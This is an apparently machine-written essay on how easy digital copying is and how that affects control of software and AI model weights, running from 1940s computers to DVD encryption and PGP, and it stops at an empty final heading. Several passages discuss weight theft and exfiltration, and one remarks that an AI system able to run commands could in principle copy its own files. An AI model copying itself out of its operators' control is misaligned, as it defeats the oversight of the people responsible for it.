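# How the Ease of Copying Shapes the Spread and Control of Software and AI Models

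## What is copied when a program or an AI model is copied?

Computer programs and artificial intelligence (AI) models are both digital files, which a computer can copy exactly, quickly and at almost no cost. This explains much of how software spreads and why its makers have so often struggled to control who uses it. The stakes are higher with AI because a leading system, though physically just a set of files, costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

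Copyability is how cheaply, exactly, quickly and secretly someone can make a working duplicate of something, and how hard it is to take the duplicate back.

### Bits, files and exact copies

A bit is a value that is either 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, and a file is a sequence of bytes that a computer stores under a name. The meaning of the bytes depends on the software that reads them. ASCII, a standard code for text, represents the capital letter A as the number 65, or 01000001 in eight bits. In another file, the same eight bits might be part of a sound recording or an instruction for the processor. A program is a set of such instructions, and data are what the instructions work on. Computers store both as bytes, so the same operation can copy either.

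Computers copy data constantly. *The Digital Dilemma* (2000), a US National Research Council study of intellectual property, points out that even looking at a document on one's own disk means copying it twice, from the disk to memory and then to the screen. Krakauer (2011) guesses in the essay *Copies* that an e-mail may be copied hundreds of times on its way to the recipient. If each copy slightly damaged the message, it would arrive as gibberish.

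A digital copy arrives intact because a digital circuit recognizes only two values. In Krakauer's example, zero volts stands for 0 and five volts for 1. Electrical noise disturbs the signal, so the receiving circuit may measure 4.3 volts, or 5.2. Both readings are far closer to five than to zero, so the circuit registers a 1 and sends out a new five-volt signal without the noise.

Bell engineers built an experimental telephone system on this principle in the 1940s. *An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation System of Toll Quality* (1948) gives the condition under which it works: the noise in each link must stay below the threshold at which a pulse becomes indistinguishable from a gap. Under that condition the equipment can regenerate the signal any number of times with no loss of quality. A signal that may take any value has no standard value to return to, so the noise of every link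 adds to the total. (The engineers paid for this with more complicated equipment at each end and a wider band of frequencies.)

Suppose that each copy adds random noise, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 volts, to a signal between zero and five volts. In an analog chain, the noise after *n* copies has a standard deviation of 0.25√*n* volts, which reaches 2.5 volts, half the full range, at the hundredth copy. In a digital chain, a bit flips only if the noise within a single copy exceeds 2.5 volts, or ten standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10²³. A file of five trillion bits could almost certainly be copied a hundred times in succession without an error.

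Scratched disks and faulty cables can corrupt a copy, so engineers check it with a checksum, or hash, which is a short number that software computes from all the bits of a file. If the copy's number differs from the original's, the copy contains an error and the computer can fetch it again. With a good hash, matching numbers mean the files are identical for all practical purposes. One user who downloaded *Kimi-K2.6*, a publicly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, checked the hashes of all 64 of its main files, 595.2 gigabytes in total, and found no mismatch.

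Analog magnetic tape cannot be copied exactly. Fleischhauer (2003), a project coordinator at the Library of Congress, described the "generation loss" that comes with each analog copy. Some of the Library's preservation copies from the 1970s were themselves deteriorating, so staff faced making copies of copies. Fleischhauer also cautioned that some digital tape formats compress the picture slightly as they record, and after enough rounds of copying the loss would presumably show. Copying a file's bits is exact, but converting the file to another format can lose something every time.

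A person's skill is even less like a file, because nobody can copy it directly from one person to another. A second surgeon needs years of training much like the first one's, and still won't have exactly the same skills.

### What the files of a model contain

Most current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple calculating units, each of which takes in numbers and passes on a result. A typical unit computes

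output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are its inputs, *f* is a fixed function, and the *w*'s are the weights, which set how strongly each input counts. The extra term *b* is also a learned number, and people usually count it among the weights.

Training sets these numbers. The developer's software runs examples through the network, measures the error *L*, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it:

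*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

with *η* a small step size. For a leading model this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Inference, the use of the finished model, runs only the first formula, with the weights held fixed. It needs neither the training examples nor the measurement of error, and so whoever obtains the weights gets the product of the training without repeating it.

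An AI model is stored on disk as ordinary files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, and one online listing of it consists of 96 numbered files, most of them about 17 gigabytes.

The files do nothing by themselves. A 2024 study of how developers might protect weights, by the American research organization RAND, lists two things that a thief would still need, computing power for inference and the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the way the units connect. RAND's researchers thought the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees must know and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Kimi K3's developer publishes the architecture, which includes 93 layers and 896 "expert" sub-networks, of which the model activates 16 for each fragment of text. A holder also needs software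 that carries out the calculation and a machine big enough to run it. The model's page on one download site names a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips, hardware that most people do not have at home.

Withholding part of a model's software does little to stop people from using the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers, fearing that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, released it without the code that turns the model's calculations into text. Users could find a substitute online.

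Reproducing a model's behavior exactly requires an exact copy of its file, but the file also has to be run correctly, which can be hard. The Kimi-K2.6 user with 64 matching files ran them on eight high-end Nvidia chips, following the official recipe, and the server produced only exclamation marks once the input passed a certain length. The user first suspected a numerical fault in the compressed weights, but withdrew the report after finding that the limit fell the longer the server ran, which suggested that something was building up in the server. Moonshot AI offers a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking whether an installation works correctly.

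### Four meanings of "copying a model"

People use the phrase for at least four different acts, and each leaves the model's maker in a different position.

Someone who downloads, buys or steals a copy of a model's weights has the same files as the maker. They can run the model, change its behavior with further training (fine-tuning) and pass it on without the maker's help. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that developers who publish weights give up the ability to control or see what users do with them.

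A company that already has a model's weights can run more instances by loading those weights onto another hundred machines. This is also copying, since each machine needs the weights in its own memory, but nobody new gains possession of them. The company can get more work done, though the increase may be smaller than the number of instances suggests. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a count of copies is a poor measure of effective capability because the outputs of parallel instances may not be independent, a weakness in the shared model may appear in all of them, and useful work may depend on local information, tools and permissions.

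A provider can give people access to a hosted model without transferring its weights. The model stays on the provider's machines, and users send requests and receive answers. Shevlane explains this by noting that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A provider can let people use the tool while keeping the information. The provider can also refuse requests, close accounts, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and data are free to everyone. Outsiders first receive a copy of the model around the middle of that scale, where access goes from fine-tuning a hosted model to downloading it.

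Imitating a model's behavior means training a different model to give similar answers, often on the original's own outputs (distillation). This produces new weights instead of copying the original's. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* describes communication as reproducing a message at another point "either exactly or approximately". In these terms, an imitation is an approximate reproduction, unlike an exact copy of the weights, and its quality depends on how well the second training run went.

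The literature has no settled vocabulary for copying. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines a "copy" as a system in which someone has replaced the training data or the learning algorithm, and examines how much of the original's trustworthiness remains. RAND's study groups "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights as a single risk. That grouping may suit a security team, but it is a poor basis for policy because protecting the weights file does little to stop someone who can imitate the model using only its answers.

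### Five parts of copyability

The cost of a copy is the money and equipment needed to make one more working duplicate, and it is natural to compare it with the cost of making the original. According to the National Research Council, a home user in 2000 could copy a compact disc holding the equivalent of about 220,000 pages onto a blank disc that cost about a dollar. Photocopying a whole book, by contrast, often cost more than buying it.

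Speed is the time from the decision to copy until the duplicate works. The compact disc took 15 minutes.

Exactness is how much of the original survives in a copy, and above all whether the copy can serve as the master for further copies. Print is fairly exact. Books set with type can show wear from one copy to the next, but according to CLIR's *States of the Artifact, 1800-2000*, text generally loses much less this way than images and sound do.

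An owner may not notice that a file has been copied, because the original stays in place, unlike a stolen machine. SecurityWeek notes that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights and leave without altering the original file. According to RAND's researchers, size helps the owner, since the weights of leading models run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to spot or block. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since a successful secret copy would leave little to document.

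Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can later disable or get back almost none of the copies. Hosting sites can take the files down, which hinders many casual users, but people who already have the files can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA points out, no single party controls.

The scores below are rough judgments. The machine tool, such as a lathe, represents goods that can't be separated from their material. The Council used the example of a sculpture, which is orders of magnitude harder to copy than a file.

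| | Cost of one more | Exactness | Speed | Concealment | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | Moderate | Text survives, sharpness fades | Hours | Fair: the copier needs time with the book | Hard, though each copy is an object someone can find |
| Machine tool | High, often near that of the original | Close, within tolerances | Weeks or months | Poor: the work needs a shop, materials and skill | Feasible: few, heavy and traceable |
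| Program | Almost nothing | Perfect | Seconds or minutes | Very good | Almost none once it has spread |
| Model weights | Almost nothing for the file, a great deal for hardware to run a large one | Perfect | Minutes to many hours | Good, less so for the largest models | Almost none once public |

Programs and model weights are nearly alike in this comparison. Large models are somewhat harder to copy than ordinary software because of their file size and the hardware a copy needs. The bottom row also assumes that the file has left the provider's machines. Until it does, the provider can cut off a user's access at any time, which is easier than repossessing a physical machine such as a lathe.

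Copies will probably remain exact, because computers could not work without exact copying. The other factors that affect how easily software and models spread depend at least partly on human arrangements. These include the price of suitable chips, the capacity of a data center's outgoing connection, whether anyone monitors that connection, and whether the owner releases the file. Laws, companies or engineers may be able to change some of them.

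## Why do computers depend on copying?

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, had no program files. A University of Pennsylvania team led by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly finished it in 1945 for the US Army, which wanted to calculate artillery trajectories. It had dozens of units for adding, multiplying, storing numbers and counting loops. When a unit finished its task, it sent a pulse down a wire to trigger the next step. The pulse carried no other information, so an operator had to determine each step in advance by plugging the wire into a particular unit and setting that unit's switches. Communications of the ACM's *Where Code Comes From* compares ENIAC to a boxed electronics kit, because each new job meant wiring the parts into a new special-purpose machine.

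Some slower machines of the time already had programs that a person could duplicate. The Harvard Mark I, for example, read coded instructions from holes in a paper tape. No tape reader could have kept up with ENIAC's circuits, so its designers put the instructions into the wiring instead. The only portable form of an ENIAC program was a paper diagram of plugs and switches. If a second ENIAC had existed, someone would have had to set everything by hand again to run the same program on it.

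### Instructions as numbers

Before ENIAC was complete, the same group began planning a successor, EDVAC, with the mathematician John von Neumann as a consultant. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) listed what a computer must hold during a long calculation, including partial results, tables, starting values and instructions. These serve different purposes, but he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". Existing machines read their instructions from cards or tape as they ran, but von Neumann argued that a really fast machine would be of limited use unless it held its instructions internally.

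The draft also recommended that everything from outside go into the memory first, never straight to the control or arithmetic circuits, so the design had a copying step from the start. In a letter of October 1945, Herman Goldstine, the Army's administrator for the project, described the machine copying its instructions from tape "before the actual program is started".

In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann argued that a computer could keep its instructions and its numbers in a single memory. A special-purpose machine has its instructions built into its structure, but an all-purpose machine must accept any instructions, so it needs somewhere to store them. They can share a memory with the numbers, rather than needing a separate one, if they are written in a numerical code and the machine has some way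 to tell an instruction from a number. Any equipment that can copy numbers can therefore copy programs too.

In von Neumann's 1945 draft, a one-bit tag in each 32-bit word marked it as a number or an instruction. When the machine stored a number over an instruction, only the part of the instruction that held a memory address would change. Later designs, including von Neumann's own at Princeton, dropped this restriction. In a machine without tags, a word counts as an instruction if the control circuits fetch it as one.

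Eckert's reasons for the change were practical. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) quotes a lecture he gave at a summer school in 1946. ENIAC's electronic memory held 200 decimal digits. By Eckert's estimate, the cables, switches and function tables (banks of switches for tables of numbers) held about 7,000 more digits of program and data, so people had to set by hand about 97% of what ENIAC stored. Moving all of that into the same kind of electronic memory was infeasible, because the 200 digits already took about 11,000 vacuum tubes, or 55 per digit, and another 7,000 digits would have needed about 385,000 more.

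Eckert's mercury delay line made a large memory affordable, so operators would no longer have to spend time on cords and plugs. Programs and data could share this one memory, and each user could divide it to suit the problem. Designers would no longer have to guess how much to reserve for each.

The delay line itself worked by copying. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which includes lectures from 1949, explains how. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turned electrical pulses into sound waves. A crystal at the other end turned the waves back into pulses, which a circuit amplified, reshaped, retimed and sent through again. The Bell engineers' telephone links regenerated signals in much the same way. A digit in the delay line had no fixed place and lasted only as long as the circuit kept copying it. Today's main memory chips also have to rewrite their contents many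 times a second.

Mauchly stressed a different benefit at a Harvard symposium in 1947. A long calculation may involve far more operations than any memory could hold as separate instructions, but the same subsequences keep recurring. The machine can store each subsequence once, and a master sequence can direct it to reuse that subsequence as often as necessary. The machine can also alter an instruction between uses. For example, a few instructions can add up a thousand numbers if the address in one of them goes up by one on each pass. The shared memory makes copies unnecessary in this case, whereas a tape without loops would have to repeat the same instructions a thousand times.

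### What "stored program" means

Historians usually call machines of the EDVAC type stored-program computers, but Haigh, Priestley and Rope object to the term. They point out that any program a machine can run must be stored somehow, even if only in cables, and that the word "program" never appears in von Neumann's draft. The earliest use of the phrase they could find was in 1949, by a small IBM team under Nathaniel Rochester. The team's experimental machine could take instructions from a plugboard, which held up to 60, or from its electronic memory and magnetic drum. The team used "stored program" to mean instructions held in the memory and drum.

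Later writers loaded much more onto the phrase. According to Haigh and colleagues, it bundles together three separate sets of ideas:

- **Code:** a program is a single sequence of coded instructions in numbered memory locations, which the machine carries out automatically and within which it can jump from place to place.
- **Architecture:** memory, control and arithmetic are separate parts, and the machine does one operation at a time.
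- **Hardware:** the machine is electronic and binary, with a large, fast memory and as few components as possible.

Computer builders in the 1940s adopted these ideas in different combinations. The ideas about code matter most for the history of copying because they turned a program into a string of symbols. Here, a "stored-program computer" is one that holds its instructions in memory as coded data, so users can load a new program without rewiring the machine.

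ENIAC's conversion in 1948 shows that coded instructions alone did not make programs easy to load. As Haigh, Priestley and Rope describe in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, von Neumann, Adele Goldstine, Jean Bartik, Nick Metropolis and others worked out a permanent wiring that let the machine decode a fixed set of instructions, most of them two digits long. To load a program, someone had to set a knob on the function tables for each decimal digit. The first adequate demonstration took place on 12 April, and a simulation of nuclear chain reactions followed within days.

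One version of that simulation had about 840 instructions. If they averaged 2.6 digits each, as Haigh and colleagues assume, somebody had to set more than 2,000 knobs to load it. ENIAC's circuits could read the function tables but couldn't write to them, so the machine couldn't copy a program into its own program memory. (It could also run instructions directly from punched cards.) The Manchester Baby, an experimental computer that ran its first program that June, kept its instructions in writable memory, but that memory held only 32 words and its operators entered everything with switches.

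EDSAC, at Cambridge, ran its first programs on 6 May 1949. A short fixed program called the initial orders, at first 31 words long, loaded them from paper tape. *Programming the EDSAC* (2022) describes this program as a combined assembler and linker that translated the symbols on a user's tape into machine instructions and joined them to library routines. EDSAC's builders created the first library of subroutines, ready-made pieces of program for common tasks.

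CSIRAC, an early Australian computer, had a library of subroutines on tape. Museums Victoria describes a wooden cabinet of pigeonholes that held numbered cardboard boxes of tested tapes. Programmers copied the subroutines they needed into their own programs instead of writing them again.

Copying was less useful between laboratories than within one. CSIRAC's library used tape with 12 holes across, while the tape for Cambridge's EDSAC had five channels, and the two machines had different instruction codes. Very few digital computers were in operation in 1951, when *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer* first came out, and the book suggested that readers could translate the Cambridge methods into the codes of other machines (Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill, 1957). A perfect copy of an EDSAC tape was of little use to anyone without an EDSAC. Software could spread widely only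 once many people owned machines that ran the same code.

### The universal machine

The idea that a single machine could carry out any other machine's instructions is older than ENIAC. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imagined machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads one square. Its state and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state comes next. A table of these rules defines the machine.

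Turing then turned the table into a number. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA in his code, and replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311. The number for an entire machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately has 47 digits.

A machine's description can be written as a number on a tape, where another machine can read it. Turing gave the full table for a universal machine, which takes any machine's description on its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. It works largely by copying. To imitate each step of another machine, it finds the rule that applies, then copies that machine's tape further along its own, with the one change the rule requires. "Copying down sequences of symbols" comes first in Turing's list of processes that nearly all machines use.

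This explains why loading a different program can turn the same hardware into a word processor or a chess player, but not why engineers built the hardware that way. Haigh and colleagues found few references to Turing's theory in discussions among people building computers in the 1940s, and they regard the link between Turing and the stored program as largely a later interpretation.

### A description used twice

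Von Neumann also asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Machine tools are normally more complicated than the things they make, which suggests that it couldn't. He answered with a thought experiment about a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts.

A machine could copy an object directly by searching over it and listing its parts and connections. Von Neumann thought this needlessly hard, because the parts connect in every direction and it is hard to track which ones the machine has covered. Any such copier would have to turn the object into a description first anyway, so it is simpler to start from the description, a linear chain of symbols that a machine can copy one at a time.

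Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The design has three parts:

- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes φ(X) and produces two copies of it, without building anything.
- C, the controller, runs B, then A, then ties the new X to the remaining copy of φ(X) and releases them.

Now let X be the combination A + B + C. The machine starts with one description, φ(A + B + C), and B copies it. A uses one of the two descriptions to build a new A + B + C, and C attaches the other to the new machine. This second machine can then reproduce in the same way, although none of its three parts could do so alone.

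A follows the description as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality* points out that copying avoids an infinite regress. If the machine had to build its child's description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes an implementation of a later design, set on a grid of cells, that also reads its tape in both ways.

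The two uses also produce different kinds of error. A random change in A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing, but a change in the description passes to the next generation. If the description includes an extra part D that plays no role in reproduction, an altered D will appear in every later copy.

A processor can run a program file, and the same file can be copied to a disk or over a network regardless of what the program does. This is why people can copy an AI model without knowing how it works, and why a program, or an AI system that can run commands on its own computer, can in principle copy its own files.

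### A program that copies itself

An imaginary computer illustrates this. It has numbered memory cells and a processor with three small stores called registers: S (for source), D (for destination) and N (for the number of cells still to copy). The program occupies six cells.

| Cell | Number in the cell | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Copies the contents of cell S into cell D |
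| 1 | 21 | Adds 1 to S |
| 2 | 22 | Adds 1 to D |
| 3 | 33 | Subtracts 1 from N |
| 4 | 44 | Goes back four cells, unless N is 0 |
| 5 | 00 | Stops |

Suppose cells 20 to 29 hold ten temperature readings. The operator sets S to 20, D to 40 and N to 10, and starts the program at cell 0. Each pass runs five instructions and copies one reading. After ten passes, a final instruction stops the program. Cells 40 to 49 now hold the same readings, and cells 20 to 29 still hold the originals.

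Then the operator sets S to 0, D to 100 and N to 6, and starts the program again. After 31 instructions, cells 100 to 105 contain 10, 21, 22, 33, 44 and 00, a copy of the program. The program needed no changes between the two runs. On the first pass, the number in cell 0 was both the instruction the processor was following and the number it was copying.

The copy works because its jump instruction is "go back four cells". If the instruction were "go to cell 0", the copy would still be exact, but it would jump into the original program after its first pass. Erasing the original would then break the copy. Real programs have similar problems when someone copies them without the other files they depend on.

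The 1948 ENIAC could not have done the second run, because its program memory was read-only. The EDVAC of von Neumann's draft would also have had trouble if cells 100 to 105 already held instructions, because it would have changed only the address part of each instruction.

### Ten copies of one download

A program that someone downloads and opens is copied many times before it does anything. The table shows a typical path on a personal computer, though some designs skip or add a step.

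| Copy | Where it is | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network card | A tiny fraction of a second |
| 2 | The operating system's network buffer, in main memory | A fraction of a second |
| 3 | The browser's own part of memory | Until the browser passes it on |
| 4 | The operating system's file cache, also in memory | Seconds to hours |
| 5 | The disk | Until somebody deletes or overwrites it |
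| 6 | Main memory again, when the user opens the program | While the program runs |
| 7–9 | Three levels of cache, small fast memories close to the processor's circuits | Until other data displace it |
| 10 | The register where the processor decodes each instruction | About a billionth of a second |

Only the fifth copy survives when the power goes off. The last four steps copy just the parts of the program in use, a few bytes at a time. A simple processor repeats the last step each time it carries out an instruction, so a loop that runs a million times makes it fetch the same few instructions a million times. The count leaves out the copies on the server and on each router, which briefly stores every packet before sending it on.

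Computers transfer data by copying it, which leaves the original in place. When a processor "loads" a number, the number stays in memory. When a user "moves" a file from one disk to another, the computer copies it and then deletes the original.

A computer cannot run a program without reading it, and reading makes a copy. Someone who wants to prevent copying therefore has to let the machine make some copies, and try to control which of them last and who can reach them. (Whether the short-lived ones count as copies in law is a separate matter.)

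Jackson's *More than just a copy* quotes and accepts the claim that "computers, by their nature, copy", but adds that what a person interacts with is more than a copy of the file. On the ZX Spectrum, a 1980s home computer, the data for a loading screen went from tape into memory almost unchanged. A modern image editor instead builds its own working model of a picture, which it can save in many formats. Similarly, copying a program's file reproduces the program but not the unsaved work and open windows of a running session.

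### What would be left without copying?

Computers, from pocket calculators to servers, must copy signals even to add. To add two binary digits, one circuit works out the digit of the sum and another works out the carry. Both circuits need the same two inputs, so each input must be copied. In a 1945 draft, von Neumann stated the general requirement that an element receiving one signal must be able to send out several of the same strength, drawing its energy from another source.

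If every computer's instructions were fixed at the factory or set by hand, nobody could copy programs, even though the circuits worked normally. Fixed-function arithmetic would still be possible, and so would calculators, tabulating machines and simple controllers for washing machines.

Computers would still be somewhat general-purpose without copyable programs, so the claim that their power depends on such programs is too strong. ENIAC, programmed with cables and switches, handled problems from weather forecasting to prime numbers. From its conversion until early 1950, it was the only computer doing useful work with programs in the new EDVAC style, even though its operators usually set those programs by hand.

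Without copying, a computer could not easily change tasks. A 100-megabyte program contains 800 million bits, and an operator who set one switch a second without a break would need about 25 years to enter it. The computer could not switch programs by itself either, because, as Haigh and colleagues note, a loader has to put instructions into memory and an operating system has to replace the ones already there.

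The only backups would be paper records like ENIAC's diagrams. A network could still carry messages, since those are data, but it could not deliver a program or a security update. Programs could be mass-distributed only on chips with the program built in, which a factory could make by the millions, much as a printer makes books. The manufacturer would decide how many copies existed, and users could not make more.

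There is little sign that the designers of the 1940s wanted programs to be easy to distribute, and there were hardly any other computers to send a program to. Eckert and Mauchly talked about setup time, memory and the length of instruction sequences. Ceruzzi's history *Reckoners* adds speed as a reason for keeping instructions and data together. The new design also needed far fewer tubes, which were bulky and unreliable. ENIAC had almost 18,000, compared with about 3,000 in EDSAC and 800 in the Pilot ACE, a British machine based on a design by Turing. According to Communications of the ACM, builders adopted the design because it was an efficient way to automate real machines.

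Eckert and Mauchly did worry about the distribution of the design itself, which they hoped to patent. William Aspray's preface to a reprint of von Neumann's draft describes what happened. Goldstine sent copies of the draft around the United States and Britain without von Neumann's knowledge and with only his name on them. Some of the Pennsylvania staff maintained that the ideas belonged to the group, which had begun to consider storing instructions inside the machine at least eight months before von Neumann joined. Eckert and Mauchly applied for their patent in 1947. Many years later, a federal court ruled that the copies Goldstine sent out in 1945 were a public disclosure, which invalidated the patent claim.

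## How well did earlier attempts to stop software copying work?

Early software makers had little reason to prevent copying. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020) reports that hardware was the main cost of computing, so vendors gave programs away with it. Most computer owners were also large, respectable organizations. A smaller firm could pay a bureau to work out its payroll on the bureau's own machine, so the firm never had the program.

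That changed when individuals began to buy computers. In 1975 Bill Gates and Paul Allen, with help from Monte Davidoff, wrote a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair, an early home computer, and owners copied the paper tapes for one another. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) complained that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had bought BASIC, and that royalties from hobbyists worked out to less than $2 for each hour spent on it. He asked readers to pay and warned that copying would "prevent good software from being written".

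The 10% figure came from the seller, and it doesn't measure piracy exactly, since some Altair owners may never have used BASIC. The warning was too gloomy, because people went on copying and Gates's company still became one of the most valuable in the world.

### Disks and dongles

Vendors next tried technical protection. Some larger computers had serial numbers that a program could check, but the early home computers did not, so vendors had to create some difference between one machine and another. Some sold a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer and that the program looked for when it ran. Others marked a good part of the disk as faulty and hid an essential piece of the program there. Standard copying tools skipped faulty areas, so the copy lacked that piece and wouldn't run. (A digital copy is exact only for the bits that the copying tool reads.)

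Most of these schemes relied on an instruction in the program that amounted to "stop if the dongle is missing". Anyone who found that instruction with a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, could overwrite it and leave the rest alone. Anderson recalls that hobbyists did this for sport and raced to release unprotected versions after each launch. Even paying customers often preferred those versions, which were easier to back up and generally more reliable.

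Most sellers of mass-market programs eventually gave up on technical protection because it annoyed customers, interfered with other software and set off antivirus alarms. In some markets, low prices did more to reduce copying. Borland launched its Turbo Pascal compiler at $49.95 in 1983, when a typical compiler cost about $500. Vendors also noticed that people who liked a pirated program often bought it later or persuaded an employer to. In 1998 Bill Gates said that if Chinese users were going to steal software, "we want them to steal ours".

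Weak protection could still work on customers who had no wish to defeat it. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control program displayed a fault message every few months. The customer then had to phone for a password, which the company gave only if the caller's name matched the license number. Anyone who understood the trick could easily defeat it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who phoned the company as instructed.

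### A copy in memory

In 1993 a US federal appeals court gave copyright owners power over the copies a computer makes just by running. MAI Systems made computers and licensed the software for them, and Peak Computer serviced those computers for MAI's customers. Whenever a Peak technician switched one on, its operating system loaded into memory. Judge Brunetti (1993), writing for the court in *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc.*, held that this loading made a copy under copyright law.

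Peak had argued that the copy in memory was not "fixed". The law requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive it for more than a transitory period. In a passage quoted by Digital Law Online, the court answered that Peak's technicians could read the computer's error log once the software had loaded, so the copy had lasted long enough. The U.S. Code let the owner of a program copy it as "an essential step" in using it, but the court treated MAI's customers as licensees, not owners, so that rule did not help them.

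*Is Turn About Fair Play?*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the case as part of a fight between manufacturers and independent repair firms over a growing service market. The case had little to do with piracy. In 1998 Congress sided with the repair firms in a new copyright law. The law's main purpose, according to the Senate's report on it, was to bring copyright "into the digital age". It lets the owner or lessee of a computer have an outside technician switch it on for maintenance or repair, provided the technician afterwards destroys the copy this makes in memory. The exception is narrow. For example, the U.S. Code defines "repair" as restoring a machine to its specified working state.

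Congress left the rest of the ruling alone. In 2008 another appeals court decided that data held in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds were not fixed, so the briefest copies may not count. Copies that stay in memory longer still count in principle, although nobody could detect or sue over most of them.

### DVDs and the darknet

Film companies had more reason than software companies to fear copying, since a film needs no technical support or updates. They encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and licensed the keys only to approved player makers. On a computer, the player program first had to authenticate itself to the disc drive using the secret scheme.

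The computer scientist David Touretzky (2001), in an expert declaration for a court case, described two ways around this check. A user could unlock the drive with an approved program and then switch to an unapproved one, because the drive couldn't detect the switch. The authentication procedure, including its 32 initial keys, had also become widely known, and several free player programs included it.

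In October 1999, about three years after the first DVD players went on sale, a small group of hackers released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued, and in 2000 a federal court rejected the magazine *2600*'s free-speech defense and ordered it to stop publishing the program. By then DeCSS had spread to websites and newsgroups worldwide and been printed on T-shirts.

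Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, treated DeCSS as a typical case. The four researchers, all at Microsoft, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content without permission, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
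2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to each other.

On these assumptions, copy protection has to be perfect to work, because one expert can break it and everyone else can download the result. The blog post *DarkNet* (2002), on Freedom to Tinker, called this "break once, infringe anywhere". A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is

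1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a million holders and only a 1 in 100,000 chance for each, a leak is more than 99.99% likely.

Biddle and colleagues predicted that people would keep sharing files efficiently whatever the courts did. They acknowledged that lawsuits had already shut down central music servers and, in effect, Napster, whose index of files ran on the company's own machines. They expected that if courts closed the global networks too, people would share within groups of friends, where popular files would still spread quickly. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price, since stronger copy protection makes the legal product worse than the pirated one.

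This prediction has held up well. File sharing survived, and the music and film businesses largely moved to streaming, which was convenient and fairly cheap. But the paper also suggests that protection can be useful. It estimates that existing systems typically lasted for "months to years", and notes that DVDs were a huge commercial success even though their copy protection, CSS, was weak. It also suggests that even poor protection could be effective when sharing was slow. In 2002 a song was easy to download, but a film was so large that only determined users would bother when they could rent it for a few dollars.

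### Unix source code and encryption

AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system, tried to control its source code, the version that programmers write and can read. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict licenses. The British security engineer Alec Muffett (2025), in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, recalls that people "largely ignored" the restrictions and secretly shared copies. In one well-known example, students photocopied John Lions's commentary on the code for almost two decades before it was published as a book in 1996.

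By Muffett's dates, AT&T's attempt to control the Unix code lasted from about 1975 to 1995. It ended because programmers wrote Linux, a free system that worked like Unix, from scratch. Once Linux was good enough, hardly anyone needed AT&T's code, whether or not it was still secret.

The US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a license. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

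The controls worked much better on companies, which had more to lose than hobbyists. Netscape, for example, gave foreign users of its web browser encryption with 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the right one of about 1.1 trillion possible keys for a test message in about eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. In 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions on retail products and on published source code. So the rules failed to keep PGP in the country for even a year, but they weakened the encryption in popular products for most of a decade. They were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could force a visitor's browser to use them.

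### Where control lasted

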